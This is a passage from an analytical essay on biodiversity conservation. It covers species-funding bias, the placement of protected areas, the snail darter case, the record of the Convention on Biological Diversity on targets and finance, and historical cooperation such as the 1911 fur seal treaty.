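Conservation money is distributed in much the same way worldwide. Guénard and colleagues (2025) traced nearly 15,000 projects, costing about $1.9 billion in total, that 37 governments and private organisations had funded over 25 years (University of Hong Kong, *Who Gets the Lion's Share*, 2025). Vertebrates received 82.9% of the money, plants and invertebrates 6.6% each, and fungi and algae together less than 0.2% (Down To Earth, *Wildlife conservation funds biased against smaller species*). Just 47 species received nearly 40% of the money for single-species projects (Faunalytics, *You Win Some, You Lose Many*).

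Comparing vertebrates with fungi is a little unfair, because scientists often know too little about fungi to say which ones are in danger. Comparisons among vertebrates avoid much of this problem. More than a thousand species of lizards and snakes are threatened, yet 87% of reptile funding went to the seven marine turtle species. Amphibians are among the most threatened vertebrates, but their funding was small and falling. Nearly a third of all funding went to species that were not threatened.

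Guénard and colleagues also found that almost 94% of threatened species had received nothing. This figure overstates the neglect, because a park can protect a lizard that has no project of its own. *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species* found at least one recorded conservation action for 58.7% of the 12,574 threatened species in the most fully assessed animal groups. Invertebrates were again less likely to have received any, though reef-building corals were an exception. Critically endangered species were less likely to have received any than near-threatened species. Some may have become critically endangered because nobody helped them earlier.

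Attention may also affect how well a CITES listing works. In the draft paper *Endangered and Exported*, Beacham examined American imports of more than 20,000 species between 2000 and 2022 and found that imports of a species fell by about 12% after the parties listed it. To see whether popularity mattered, Beacham compared mammals, which people tend to find appealing, with reptiles in a smaller sample, and found that listing reduced imports only among the mammals. Beacham's explanation is that campaigners and journalists watch the mammal trade more closely, so governments are more careful about it.

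This is weaker evidence than the spending studies. An animal's class is a crude measure of its popularity, and many traded reptiles are pets, so people's liking for them may sustain the trade. Imports also rose just before listing, either because traders were stocking up or because the parties had listed species in response to growing trade, which makes the later fall hard to interpret.

### Steep, high and far from town

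Most large reserves are on land, and somebody has to give up the chance to farm, log or build there. In *High and Far*, Joppa and Pfaff (2009) examined the protected areas of 147 countries. They divided each country into one-kilometre squares and calculated which features of a square made it more likely to be protected. The table counts only the countries where a feature made a statistically significant difference.

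| Protected land is more likely to be | Countries where this is true | Countries where the opposite is true |
|---|---|---|
| Steep | 107 | 25 |
| High | 88 | 52 |
| Far from roads | 108 | 26 |
| Far from cities | 107 | 33 |
| Poor for farming | 76 | 56 |
| In regions with fewer vertebrate species | 80 | 50 |

The result for farming could be due to chance, but the others are unlikely to be. The strictest reserves were on even steeper and more remote land than the rest. Joppa and Pfaff concluded that governments had put their reserves where they could prevent the least clearing, because few people wanted to clear that land anyway. This also makes reserves look more effective than they are, since a forest on a mountainside may still be standing because the slope is too steep for tractors rather than because it is a park.

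Some of the bias may have innocent explanations. A government can't make a wilderness park out of a suburb, and people may protect mountains because they are beautiful as well as cheap. The US National Wildlife Refuge System is one exception to the bias, as it tends to protect low, fertile land because many birds breed there. It still fits the premise fairly well, because American duck hunters have helped to pay for refuges since the 1930s through the stamps they must buy.

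Later studies make it harder to blame a shortage of money. In *Bias in protected-area location and its effects on long-term aspirations*, Venter, Magrach and colleagues looked at the reserves that governments created between 2004 and 2014, when many had promised to protect places important to biodiversity. The new reserves still avoided farmland and did not favour places with many threatened vertebrates. They brought 85 more threatened species under adequate protection, but governments could have covered 2,553 for the same cost if they had chosen the sites to protect threatened species. Governments probably had other priorities, such as avoiding conflict with farmers.

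*Global prioritization schemes vary in their impact on the placement* (Tjaden-McClement, Naidoo and colleagues, 2025) offers a good way to learn what governments want from reserves. The study uses two rival maps of places to protect, which conservation scientists published around 2000. Biodiversity Hotspots marked regions that had at least 1,500 plant species found nowhere else and had already lost over 70% of their natural habitat. Last of the Wild marked the largest areas with the least human disturbance. The researchers compared the land marked on each map with similar unmarked land in the same country.

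Between 1980 and 2021, the protected share of the hotspots grew from 5.3% to 12.1%, but comparable land gained protection just as fast, so the map made no detectable difference there. In the wild areas, protection sped up after the map appeared, and by 2021 this had added about 322,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Poland. The researchers had to leave out most of the hotspot land because they found nothing similar to compare it with. Still, governments seem to have taken scientific advice when it pointed to land that would have been easy to protect anyway.

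Wealth also affects which places people protect. In *The socioeconomic and environmental niche of protected areas reveals global conservation gaps*, Mouillot, Velez and colleagues (2024) used fourteen social and environmental factors, such as temperature, travel time to a city and a country's level of development, to predict which places were protected. Their model had no information about which species lived in each place, but it was right for 74% of places on land and 88% at sea. Reserves cluster in developed countries with many non-governmental organisations, where one would expect to find the most people with the time and money to care about wildlife.

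The pattern has continued into this decade. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that Australia's reserves grew mainly in regions that already had relatively high coverage, and that many regions with little protection in 2010 had gained almost none by 2022. At sea, Fleury, O'Hara and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing reducing impacts on species to minimize residual reserves*, blame targets such as 30% by 2030 for encouraging governments to designate huge reserves in waters that few people use. They planned hypothetical reserves for 773 threatened marine species. A plan that aimed to reduce harm to each species did slightly better than one that aimed to cover 30% of its range, while needing 60% less area and costing the fishing industry 40% less. But they consider the cheaper plan probably unrealistic because it would close busy fishing grounds, and the owners of boats that use them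 could lose a great deal and would object.

### The snail darter

The best-known evidence against the premise concerns a fish protected under the US Endangered Species Act of 1973. The Act passed the House of Representatives by 390 votes to 12 and the Senate by 92 to 0 (Shogren and Tschirhart 1999). It refers to the ecological, educational, historical, recreational and scientific value of species, which is mostly value to people. But Section 7 required federal agencies not to endanger the existence of any listed species, with no exception for species that have no such value.

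The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that builds dams and sells electricity, began work on the Tellico Dam in Tennessee in 1967. It moved many people from their homes and farms to make room for a reservoir of 16,500 acres (67 square kilometres), according to *Tellico Dam Project (Snail Darters) and Supreme Court Case*. In August 1973 a zoologist, David Etnier, found an unfamiliar fish, later named the snail darter, in the stretch of the Little Tennessee River that the reservoir would cover. It was six to nine centimetres long and ate mostly snails and insects. The government listed it as endangered in 1975, when it had not been found anywhere else, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Removal of the Snail Darter From the Federal List* (2022). By then the dam was 70% to 80% complete.

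Nobody ate snail darters or fished for them, and few people had heard of them. A law student, Hiram Hill, and his teacher Zygmunt Plater sued to stop the dam. Many of their allies had already been fighting it because farmers were losing their land, anglers prized the river's trout, and the reservoir would flood the sites of old Cherokee towns. The fish gave them all a legal argument that the farms, trout and town sites had not.

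The trial court dismissed the suit, but an appeals court ordered the work to stop, and in June 1978 the Supreme Court agreed, six to three, according to EBSCO. Congress had kept funding the dam, and its committees had sometimes said that the Act did not apply to a project so near completion. The Court ruled that the Act made no such exception. According to Justia's summary, Congress had intended to reverse the trend towards extinction "whatever the cost". Chief Justice Warren Burger added that Congress considered the value of endangered species "incalculable". In *A Critique of TVA v. Hill*, the Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents property owners, objects that nothing in the text of the Act supports this.

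In 1978 Congress limited the Act by creating a committee of senior officials who could exempt projects from it. The committee considered Tellico in early 1979 and unanimously refused an exemption, because the dam's benefits would not cover the cost of finishing it. The dam's supporters in Congress then added an exemption for Tellico to a spending bill. President Jimmy Carter signed it that September, and within weeks the TVA had closed the gates and begun to flood the valley. The snail darter lost its river because a poor investment had determined supporters in Congress, not because people had a great need for the dam.

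The species survived anyway. While the case was going on, the TVA had moved some of the fish to another river, and biologists later found wild populations that nobody had known about. In October 2022 the government took the snail darter off the endangered list, the fifth fish to leave it through recovery, as the Department of the Interior (2022) announced. (Ichthyologists led by a team at Yale argued in 2025 that it had never been a separate species, only an eastern population of the stargazing darter.)

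The case is weaker evidence against the premise because much of the pressure came from allies who valued the river. But the Act still had an effect of its own. An agency moved snail darters to a new home because the law protected them, even though the fish threatened the dam it wanted.

### Species brought back from the brink

People have helped other obscure species besides the snail darter. Greenwald, Suckling and colleagues estimate in *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (2019) that the Act has prevented about 291 extinctions. Only four species have definitely died out after coming under its protection, although another 22 may have. The researchers work for the Center for Biological Diversity, which campaigns for strict enforcement of the Act, and their estimate depends on an assumption about how many species would have died out without it.

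Bolam and colleagues (2021) asked specialists to judge which birds and mammals would have disappeared without conservation work. They concluded that this work had prevented between 28 and 48 extinctions since 1993. Fifteen species had died out or probably had over the same period, so extinction rates would have been 2.9 to 4.2 times as high without it. *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* also reports this result. The estimates rest on expert judgement about what would have happened without conservation, but the specialists knew the species well, and some cases are hard to dispute. For example, only four Mauritius kestrels were alive in the wild in 1974, and there are now a couple of hundred.

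*The positive impact of conservation action* (Langhammer et al., 2024) provides stronger evidence on the broader question of whether conservation works. It combined 186 studies that compared places or species people had acted to conserve with similar ones they had not. In two-thirds of cases, conservation improved matters or at least slowed the decline. The true share could be lower, because researchers may be more likely to study projects they expect to succeed.

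None of this contradicts the premise by itself, because the premise predicts that species people care about will recover with help while the rest keep declining. The important question is which species get help. Smith, Ewen and colleagues (2026), in *Inevitable fates*, followed birds and mammals whose wild populations had fallen below 50 at some point since 1950. Of the 141 species whose outcome they could judge, 51 had received direct help, such as killing rats, putting up nest boxes or breeding the animals in captivity. Of these 51, 31 recovered to at least 100 animals and six died out. Of the other 90, two recovered and 33 died out. Laws and reserves were not linked to recovery unless people also did this kind of practical work.

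The gap is very large, even if conservationists chose some of the easier cases. Nearly two-thirds of the species closest to extinction still got no direct help, even though all of them were birds and mammals, the animals that people like best. But few people outside Australia had heard of the Lord Howe woodhen, a flightless brown bird, when conservationists began to breed it in 1980. About two dozen were left then, and by 2024 there were 1,638. Conservationists seem to have helped it more because it was rare than because of how it looked.

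### How much the premise can claim

The evidence suggests that the premise, that people protect species only as far as they value them, usually holds. A species' appeal predicts spending on it better than its risk of extinction does, and governments put reserves where few people object. But the premise does not always hold if valuing a species means feeling affection for that particular species. In the 1990s a California county had to move the site of a planned hospital, at a cost of several million dollars, to leave room for the Delhi Sands flower-loving fly. A few entomologists admired the fly, but most local people regarded it as a joke or a nuisance.

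A defender can reply that Americans valued a more general principle, that people should not exterminate any species. Congress had voted for this principle by a huge majority in 1973, before anyone had proposed to protect the snail darter or the fly, so the reply does not circularly infer the principle from the fly's survival. The revised premise can also be tested. If it is right, the principle should protect unloved species while the burden is modest, and give way when protection would seriously hurt people with political influence.

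So far the prediction has mostly held. The hospital moved, but Congress exempted Tellico Dam. Congress kept the Act itself, which still protects hundreds of species that most voters could not name, and no legislators succeeded in using the snail darter's unpopularity to repeal it. Once people have written a general rule and given courts the power to enforce it, each species no longer has to win public affection on its own, though enough people must still support the rule.

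## Why does habitat loss continue under the biodiversity convention?

The US Endangered Species Act could delay a dam because a court had the power to stop the work. Nearly every country has joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, but nobody can force a government to comply with it. The parties agree on global targets, choose their own contributions and report on their own progress. They fully met none of their targets for 2020 and are on course to meet only one of those for 2030. They are especially far behind on finance and subsidies, which help determine whether farmers and companies clear land.

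### How the convention works

The convention took effect in December 1993 and now has 196 parties, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *28th Meeting of the CBD Subsidiary Body* (2026). The United States signed it but never ratified it. Article 6 requires each party to draw up a national biodiversity plan, and Article 8 requires it to set up protected areas. Both articles contain qualifications. For example, a party has to set up protected areas only "as far as possible and as appropriate", and it judges for itself what is possible.

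About once a decade the parties also adopt global targets. A target to conserve 30% of the world's land doesn't oblige any one country to conserve 30% of its own. Each government sets national targets, writes a plan for meeting them and later reports its progress. The Secretariat combines the reports, and the parties discuss the result at their conference. If the national targets add up to less than the global one, no rule sets out which countries should do more.

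Governments also face no penalty for missing their own targets. In February 2025 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) confirmed that they would review progress in a "facilitative, non-intrusive and non-punitive manner". They do not rank countries or assess them individually. *Operationalizing the biodiversity Global Review to strengthen CBD effectiveness* (Landry, Kok and colleagues, 2026) describes two tougher options. Some states could put pressure on others from outside the convention, for example through trade sanctions, or all of them could agree to penalties within it. But many governments are wary of giving up authority, so the paper concentrates on improving the existing, gentler process.

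CITES is somewhat stricter, since its parties can suspend trade in listed species with a member that breaks the rules. The biodiversity convention doesn't regulate trade, so it can't use this penalty. It can offer poorer countries money for conservation, but only as much as richer ones contribute. Its lack of penalties has probably helped it attract so many members, including the countries with most of the world's tropical forest.

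### From Aichi to Montreal

In 2010 the parties met in Aichi, Japan, and adopted twenty targets for 2020. One was to at least halve the rate of loss of natural habitats, including forests. Another was to protect 17% of land and 10% of coastal and marine areas, and a third was to end or reform subsidies that harm biodiversity.

The Secretariat's final assessment, *Global Biodiversity Outlook 5* (2020), concluded that the world had fully met none of the twenty targets and partly met six. Deforestation had slowed by about a third, less than the promised half. Governments had made little progress on subsidies. They did best on protected areas, roughly reaching the promised size, but they fell short of the target's requirements that reserves be well managed and cover the places that matter most for biodiversity.

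By 2020 only about half of the parties had turned the Aichi targets into national ones, according to the CBD's *Summary, conclusions and key messages of the global review of collective progress* (2026). The parties tried to correct this in December 2022 by adopting the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which has 23 targets for 2030. By mid-2026, 82% of parties had set matching national targets, and on average each party's targets touched on 22 of the 23.

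Three of the new targets concern habitat directly. Target 1 is to nearly stop the loss of "areas of high biodiversity importance" by 2030, mainly through better planning of land and sea use. Target 2 is to have at least 30% of degraded ecosystems under effective restoration. Target 3, often called "30 by 30", is to conserve at least 30% of land and sea.

A country could meet Target 3 and still lose most of its forest. If forest covers 70% of its land, the government could put 30% of the country into forest reserves and let farmers clear the other 40%. Target 1 would be the main obstacle to this clearing, but it applies only to areas of high biodiversity importance, and governments can disagree about which those are. The Aichi target aimed for a smaller reduction in habitat loss but covered all natural habitats.

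### The first global review

The CBD's *State of Biodiversity Action* (2026), launched four days before the conference in Yerevan, is the first global report on progress under the new framework. Nearly 90% of parties had set national targets and more than 70% had submitted reports, but fewer than half of the targets that governments assessed were on track, according to the CBD's *UN Secretary-General launches first global assessment of progress* (2026).

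The Secretariat gave each global target a score from 0 to 1. Half of the score reflects what governments reported about their own targets and how much of the global target their targets cover. The other half comes from indicators such as the area of protected land. The table's figures for Targets 1 to 4 come from Carbon Brief's guide to the final report, and the others come from the revised draft that the CBD published in July.

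| Target | National targets on track or achieved | Progress according to indicators | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan land and sea use, and stop losing important areas | 49% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2. Restore 30% of degraded ecosystems | 46% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 3. Conserve 30% of land and sea | 50% | 25% | 0.38 |
| 4. Halt extinctions that people cause | 36% | 0% | 0.25 |
| 8. Limit the effects of climate change on biodiversity | 43% | 50% | 0.75 |
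| 16. Make consumption sustainable | 29% | 75% | 0.38 |
| 18. Cut harmful subsidies | 26% | 33% | 0.17 |
| 19. Raise money for biodiversity | 33% | 25% | 0.13 |
| 23. Ensure gender equality in conservation | 42% | 25% | 0.13 |

Targets that depend on ministries other than the environment ministry are among the furthest behind. The targets on finance and gender equality have the lowest scores, followed by subsidies. Environment ministries negotiate under the convention and run most of the reserves, but they usually don't control farm payments, taxes or the national budget.

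The scores are rough. Targets 1 and 2 have very similar figures in the first two columns, yet Target 2's overall score is twice as high. Target 8, on climate change, is the only one in the top band, which is why people say the world is on course for one target out of 23. But governments thought that fewer than half of their own climate targets were on track, and only 18% of governments supplied any numbers.

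The scores also measure government action more than the state of nature. The CBD acknowledged in July that it was too early to detect any effect of the framework on biodiversity. The Red List Index, one of the few indicators that track species directly, falls as species move closer to extinction. It has kept falling since 2020, according to the CBD's *Draft global report on collective progress* (2026).

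Governments argued over these findings at a preparatory meeting in Nairobi in the summer of 2026. China and Brazil wanted the parties to distinguish a failure to act from a lack of data, which is reasonable, since a country may be protecting a wetland it hasn't measured. Caribbean countries complained that the report had "rendered [them] invisible". The Earth Negotiations Bulletin also reports that several participants didn't want to copy the report's main messages into the decision, because that would amount to endorsing them.

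At Yerevan the parties kept the main warning, noting "with deep concern" that they would miss the 2030 targets unless they sped up rapidly, and urged each other to do so, Carbon Brief reported. They also agreed on a list of priorities, the Yerevan Pathway, which includes reforming subsidies and giving developing countries more support. The second review is due at the conference after next, according to the CBD's *Global review of collective progress*. That conference should take place in 2030, too late to correct course.

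### What governments have protected

Governments have continued to create reserves. According to the draft report, they protected or otherwise conserved about 17% of the world's land and 18% of national waters in 2020, and more than 20% of each by 2025. The gain on land is uncertain. Outlook Business' *UN Biodiversity Reports Warn of Declining Species as Conservation Efforts Struggle* reported that a UN count in 2024 found only 17.6%. Either way, current national pledges would not bring the total to 30%.

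Only about 10% of the whole ocean is protected. The high seas, which belong to no state, make up more than 60% of its surface, and reserves cover just 1.66% of them, according to the conservation union IUCN. If governments protected nothing more there, they would need to protect almost three-quarters of their own waters to reach 30% of the ocean. A treaty on the high seas, in force since January 2026, gives governments a way to create reserves there together.

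As the previous section described, many reserves are in places few people wanted to farm. The UN Statistics Division's *Life on land* tracks more than 16,600 sites that scientists consider critical to the survival of species and ecosystems. On average, reserves covered 25% of each site in 2000 and 45% in 2025, but progress has largely stalled since 2015, halfway through the Aichi decade, and has not clearly resumed under the new framework.

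A designated reserve may also get little protection in practice. Some governments told the Secretariat that they might designate enough reserves to reach 30% but lacked the managers, plans or rangers to protect them effectively. Nearly all reported a shortage of qualified staff. Poorer countries often pay for reserves with foreign grants that last only a few years, so the work can stop when a grant runs out. Down To Earth's *Protected areas expanding fast but failing to halt nature loss, studies warn* describes studies that found biodiversity was still declining inside many protected sites.

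### Forests and wetlands

Satellites make forest loss easier to measure than most other habitat loss. In 2024 the tropics lost about 6.7 million hectares of primary forest (old forest that people have not cleared in recent times), according to University of Maryland data that the World Resources Institute published in 2025. That was nearly twice the loss in 2023 and the most in at least two decades. The year was unusually hot and dry, and fires caused almost half of the loss, so 2024 is a poor guide to the trend.

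Deforestation has slowed since the 1990s, but people still clear an area roughly the size of Iceland every year. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated in its 2025 forest assessment that the world lost 10.9 million hectares of forest a year between 2015 and 2025, compared with 17.6 million in the 1990s. These figures count only forest that people converted to another use, such as pasture, so they leave out most fires.

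Wetlands, which have their own treaty, the Convention on Wetlands, are in a similar position. The convention's *Global Wetland Outlook 2025* estimated that the world had lost 411 million hectares of wetlands since 1970, about 22%. Losses continue at around half a percent a year, and about a quarter of the remaining wetlands are in poor condition. Over the past decade, governments increased the area of the wetlands they list as internationally important by 24%, to nearly 258 million hectares, according to the draft report. Over the same period, farmers and builders continued to drain wetlands that are not on the list.

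### The money for nature and the money against it

Target 19 is to raise at least $200 billion a year for biodiversity by 2030 from all public and private sources. As part of this, richer countries promised developing countries at least $20 billion a year by 2025 and $30 billion by 2030. Between 2020 and 2023 they reported only $17.7 billion in total. The highest annual figure was $5.2 billion, in 2023, according to Dunne, Dwyer and Chandrasekhar (2026), in *World falling short on 22 of 23 nature targets for 2030*. These figures are minimums because some aid is missing from the reports, and complete data for 2025 are not yet available. Carbon Brief still says that donors missed the 2025 goal.

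At Yerevan, some of the larger economies wanted emerging countries to start paying too. Under the compromise, countries that want to join the donor list can "signal interest" in confidential talks before the next conference, in 2028. Almost $2 billion in new funding was announced around the meeting, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity, but delegates pointed to a 27% fall in environmental funding for 2026 to 2030.

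Most conservation money comes from governments spending at home. They reported spending $135.9 billion this way over the same four years, out of $186.4 billion from all sources. Many said they often put defence, food security and infrastructure ahead of biodiversity when they draw up their budgets.

The framework was meant to close an estimated $700 billion annual shortfall in biodiversity finance, mostly by cutting $500 billion a year in subsidies that harm nature rather than by raising new money. Such subsidies can destroy habitat even if nobody intends them to. Suppose a landowner can earn $35 a year from a hectare of standing forest and $30 from grazing cattle there, and so keeps the forest. If the government then pays farmers $10 a year for every hectare of pasture, grazing brings in $40 and the landowner does better by clearing the forest.

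Under Target 18, governments were to identify their harmful subsidies by 2025 and then cut them by at least $500 billion a year by 2030, starting with the worst. Most missed the first deadline, according to Carbon Brief's *84% of nations miss deadline to identify ‘nature-harming’ subsidies by 2025*. Dunne and colleagues report that about half of all countries have set some target for reforming these subsidies, but only 5% have said by how much they will reduce them. More countries have promised to expand payments that help nature, which is easier because nobody loses income.

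The table compares the promises with the reported sums. The first figure comes from the UN Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature 2026*, and the others come from Dunne and colleagues.

| Money per year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Spending and investment that harm nature, 2023 | $7.3 trillion |
| Promised cut in harmful subsidies by 2030 | At least $500 billion |
| Harmful subsidies that 22 countries reported, average for 2022 to 2025 | $67 billion |
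| Promised finance for biodiversity from all sources by 2030 | At least $200 billion |
| Finance for biodiversity that countries reported, four-year average | $47 billion |
| Promised finance for developing countries by 2025 | At least $20 billion |
| International public finance that countries reported, 2023 | $5.2 billion |

The $7.3 trillion is more than 36 times the 2030 goal of $200 billion for biodiversity finance. About a third of it is public subsidies, and the rest is private investment in industries such as energy and utilities. The comparison exaggerates the damage, because a dollar invested in a power station doesn't destroy a dollar's worth of habitat. UNEP also counts $220 billion a year of spending on what it calls nature-based solutions. That is already above the goal, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because UNEP uses a different definition from the convention's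 and doesn't rely on reports from countries.

Harmful subsidies are hard to remove because their recipients notice the loss at once, while the benefits of reform are spread thinly across everyone else. Several governments mentioned "entrenched interests" in their reports. They also disagree about which subsidies are harmful. Harmful subsidies may have fallen by about 20% between 2022 and 2024, but only a minority of countries reported consistently enough to show this.

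### Damage that moves elsewhere

Protecting one place can push harm to another, which conservation researchers call *leakage*. If a government turns farmland into a reserve and people go on eating as much as before, farmers somewhere else will grow part of the missing food. They may clear new land for it. For each square kilometre that the government restores, the net gain for biodiversity is

b − L × (y / y′) × b′

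Here b is the gain from restoring a square kilometre at home, and b′ is the loss from clearing one elsewhere. L is the share of the lost harvest that farmers replace on newly cleared land. The crop yields at home and elsewhere are y and y′.

Suppose farmers replace half of the lost harvest (L = 0.5) on land that yields half as much (y / y′ = 2). They then clear one square kilometre for every one that the government restores. The reserve does five times as much harm as good if the cleared land is five times as valuable for biodiversity as the restored land, but five times as much good as harm if it is a fifth as valuable.

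Balmford and colleagues (2025), in *Time to fix the biodiversity leak*, estimated how two hypothetical restoration projects would affect biodiversity at home and abroad. The first restored soybean farms in Brazil, which would push some production to countries such as Argentina and the United States. Brazil is so rich in species that the gains there would be about five times the harm elsewhere. The second restored cropland in Britain. Farmers in countries such as Australia, Germany, Italy and Ukraine would make up for the lost harvest, and because these countries have more species to lose, the harm would be about five times the gain. Better yields or lower demand could reduce the amount of production that moves abroad, but the estimates still show that a country can move towards the 30% target while reducing biodiversity worldwide.

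Governments tend to protect remote, infertile land, where reserves displace few farms and so cause little leakage, but also prevent little clearing. Leakage will matter more if governments start to protect the fertile land where many threatened species live.

Rich countries get much of their food and timber from other countries' forests. *Global biodiversity loss from outsourced deforestation* (Wiebe and Wilcove, 2025) combined trade data with maps of deforestation and of the ranges of 7,593 forest vertebrates. It found that demand from 24 developed countries caused 13.3% of these species' worldwide range loss between 2001 and 2015, not counting losses within those countries. On average, each country caused 15 times as much loss abroad as at home. For a quarter of the critically endangered species, these imports caused more than half of the range loss.

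The study shows how much damage a country can do abroad without any of it counting against its own 30%. It does not quite measure leakage, because many rich countries cleared most of their forests centuries ago, so they had little left to destroy at home, and they would import coffee and palm oil even if they had no reserves. Target 16 is meant to deal with consumption, but according to the CBD, fewer than half of the parties' national targets cover any part of it.

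### Whether things would have been worse

Defenders of the convention can argue that habitat loss would have been worse without it. The convention has paid for parks in poor countries, trained officials and given environment ministers an argument to use against their colleagues. Deforestation has slowed since the 1990s, and the amount of protected land has roughly doubled. Continuing losses don't prove that an agreement is useless, just as the antelope herd can keep shrinking under a CITES listing but shrink less than it would without one.

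Nobody has been able to test properly whether the convention as a whole slows habitat loss. Heid and Márquez-Ramos could compare species that CITES listed with species it did not, but almost every country has belonged to the biodiversity convention since the 1990s, so researchers have no similar group of non-members to compare with members. The United States has not joined, but it is only one country and has unusually strong conservation laws of its own.

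Researchers can test some of the steps between the convention and its effect on habitat. The convention clearly influences what governments write down, since most now have national targets that closely follow the global ones. There is also good evidence that reserves slow deforestation. *A forest loss report card for the world's protected areas* (Wolf et al., 2021) compared more than 18,000 reserves with similar unprotected land and found that protection reduced the rate of forest loss by 41%.

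These results allow a rough estimate of how much the convention has reduced deforestation. Suppose it deserves credit for all the land that governments have added to reserves since 2020, about 3% of the total, and that this land would otherwise have lost forest at the average rate. Reducing the loss there by 41% would lower the world's deforestation by a little over 1%. Counting all the growth in reserves since the early 1990s would raise this to about 5%. Both figures are probably too high, because governments would have created some of the reserves anyway, many are on land that few people wanted to clear, and some of the clearing will have moved elsewhere. But the estimate leaves out anything the convention achieved outside reserves, such as better laws.

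Forest clearing in the Brazilian Amazon suggests that national politics affects habitat loss much more than the convention does. Clearing fell from about 27,800 square kilometres in 2004 to 4,600 in 2012, rose to 13,000 in 2021 and fell to 5,800 in the year to July 2025, according to Brazil's space agency. The declines largely came when governments enforced forest laws more strictly, and clearing largely rose when enforcement weakened. Brazil belonged to the convention throughout and faced no penalty under it when clearing rose.

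## Is wildlife lost because states fail to cooperate or because they do not care?

Habitat loss has continued for more than thirty years under the biodiversity convention, and two explanations fit the record. Governments may want to keep more wildlife than they do, but each relies on the others to protect it, which economists call free-riding. Or governments may want other things more than wildlife. Better coordination would have saved the habitat only in the first case.

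Suppose ten states share a migratory bird, and each can protect its marshes for $100 million a year. Because the birds visit all ten states, protecting one state's marshes is worth b a year to each of the ten. A state acting alone protects its marshes only if b is more than $100 million. If all ten agree to protect theirs, each pays $100 million and gains 10b, so the agreement is worthwhile whenever b is more than $10 million.

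If b is $30 million, the birds disappear without an agreement and survive with one. If b is $5 million, they disappear either way. Without an effective agreement, a visitor would see drained marshes in both cases, and perhaps a treaty that nobody keeps.

Telling the two causes apart requires cases in which coordination changed while people's wishes stayed the same, or the reverse. No historical case is perfect, but several come fairly close.

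| Case | What the parties wanted | Coordination | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur seals before 1911 | Sealskins | Weak | The herd came close to collapse |
| Fur seals after 1911 | Sealskins | Strong | The herd recovered |
| Screwworm flies, 1960s to 2000s | No flies | Strong | The flies vanished from North and Central America |
| Screwworm flies since 2023 | No flies | Weaker | The flies returned as far as the United States |
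| Ozone layer since 1987 | Mainly human health | Strong | Wildlife gained protection too |
| European farming since 1962 | Plentiful food | Strong | Farmland birds declined |
| Brazilian Amazon, 2019 to 2022 | More farmland | One government | Clearing rose |
| Brazilian Amazon since 2023 | Less clearing | One government | Clearing fell |

### The fur seal treaty

Northern fur seals spend most of the year at sea and breed on a few islands in the North Pacific. The largest herd breeds on the Pribilof Islands, which the United States acquired with Alaska in 1867. The government earned substantial royalties from sealskins. In 1872 it sent Henry Wood Elliott, a young artist and naturalist, to find the most profitable way to manage the herd, according to NOAA's *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*.

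Hunters on land could pick out young male seals. One adult male mates with many females, so the herd could lose many young males and still produce nearly as many pups. Crews who shot seals at sea could not select them as easily. They killed many nursing mothers, whose pups starved on the islands, and many of the seals they hit sank before anyone could reach them.

In 1893 an international tribunal rejected the United States' claim to authority over seals in the open sea and wrote its own rules to preserve the herd. The rules failed and sealing at sea increased, according to *The Bering Sea Fur Seal Arbitration*. In 1897 the United States banned its own citizens from sealing at sea, but the law-journal note *North Pacific Sealing Convention* reports that this did not stop Canadian and Japanese ships. The United States also agreed on a treaty with Japan and Russia that year. According to the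 archive entry for the *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter*, the treaty could take effect only if Britain joined, but Britain, which then handled Canada's foreign affairs, refused.

All four powers finally signed the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals* in July 1911, which banned hunting fur seals at sea in the North Pacific north of the thirtieth parallel. Any party's navy could seize a ship that broke the ban. The parties closed their ports to sealers and refused to import skins without a certificate from the country that owned the breeding islands. The ban exempted Indigenous people who hunted from canoes without firearms.

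Under the treaty, the United States and Russia also paid Canada and Japan to stop, giving each of them 15% of the skins taken on American and Russian islands every year. If the Americans took 20,000 skins, Canada and Japan received 3,000 each without sending out a ship. Japan, which had a small herd of its own, gave 10% of its skins to each of the other three countries. The United States also paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each in advance, and could later withhold skins of the same value. Theorists of international cooperation still study the arrangement, and the economist Scott Barrett (2003) gave it a chapter in *Environment and Statecraft*.

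The Pribilof herd grew from about 200,000 seals in 1912 to well over a million by 1940, even though there was still demand for sealskins. Some of this growth may be due to the United States, which stopped commercial killing on the islands for the first five years. But sparing seals on land would have achieved little while ships waited offshore to shoot them, so this pause probably depended on the treaty as well. The fur seals are therefore strong evidence that free-riding can nearly destroy an animal that every party wants to keep, and that an agreement can save it.

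However, the parties wanted the seals for their skins. Russia and Japan promised to kill at least 5% of the seals on their islands each year during the last ten years of the treaty's fifteen-year term, with a limit to protect the supply of young males. Presumably the other parties feared that they would otherwise lose their share.

The herd's later history is less well known but more informative about the role of values. A new treaty in 1957, the *Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals*, kept the ban on sealing at sea. But managers believed that a smaller herd would produce more surviving young, and fishermen complained that the seals ate their fish. Between 1956 and 1968, hunters killed some 300,000 females, mostly on the Pribilofs. The herd shrank and did not rebound as the managers had predicted. The four governments were still cooperating closely, but for a time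 they wanted a smaller herd.

### Getting rid of unwanted species

Eradication also needs cooperation, because a country that rids itself of a pest can get it back from its neighbours. Rinderpest, a virus that killed most of the cattle it infected, contributed to a famine in Ethiopia around 1890. From 1994 an international programme coordinated vaccination and testing. The last known outbreak was in Kenya in 2001, and governments declared the virus gone in 2011.

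The rinderpest virus killed wild animals as well as cattle. Vets trying to protect cattle around the Serengeti vaccinated them in the 1950s and 1960s. The disease then disappeared from the wildebeest there, and their numbers rose from about 250,000 to more than a million.

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, and its maggots eat the living flesh. To eradicate it, the United States bred huge numbers of the flies, sterilised them with radiation and dropped them from aeroplanes. A female mates only once, so one that mates with a sterile male leaves no young. The country had got rid of the fly by 1966 and then, with its partners, drove it south through Mexico and Central America, according to Gibbs (2026), in *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*. A joint American and Panamanian programme held it at the southern end of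 Panama.

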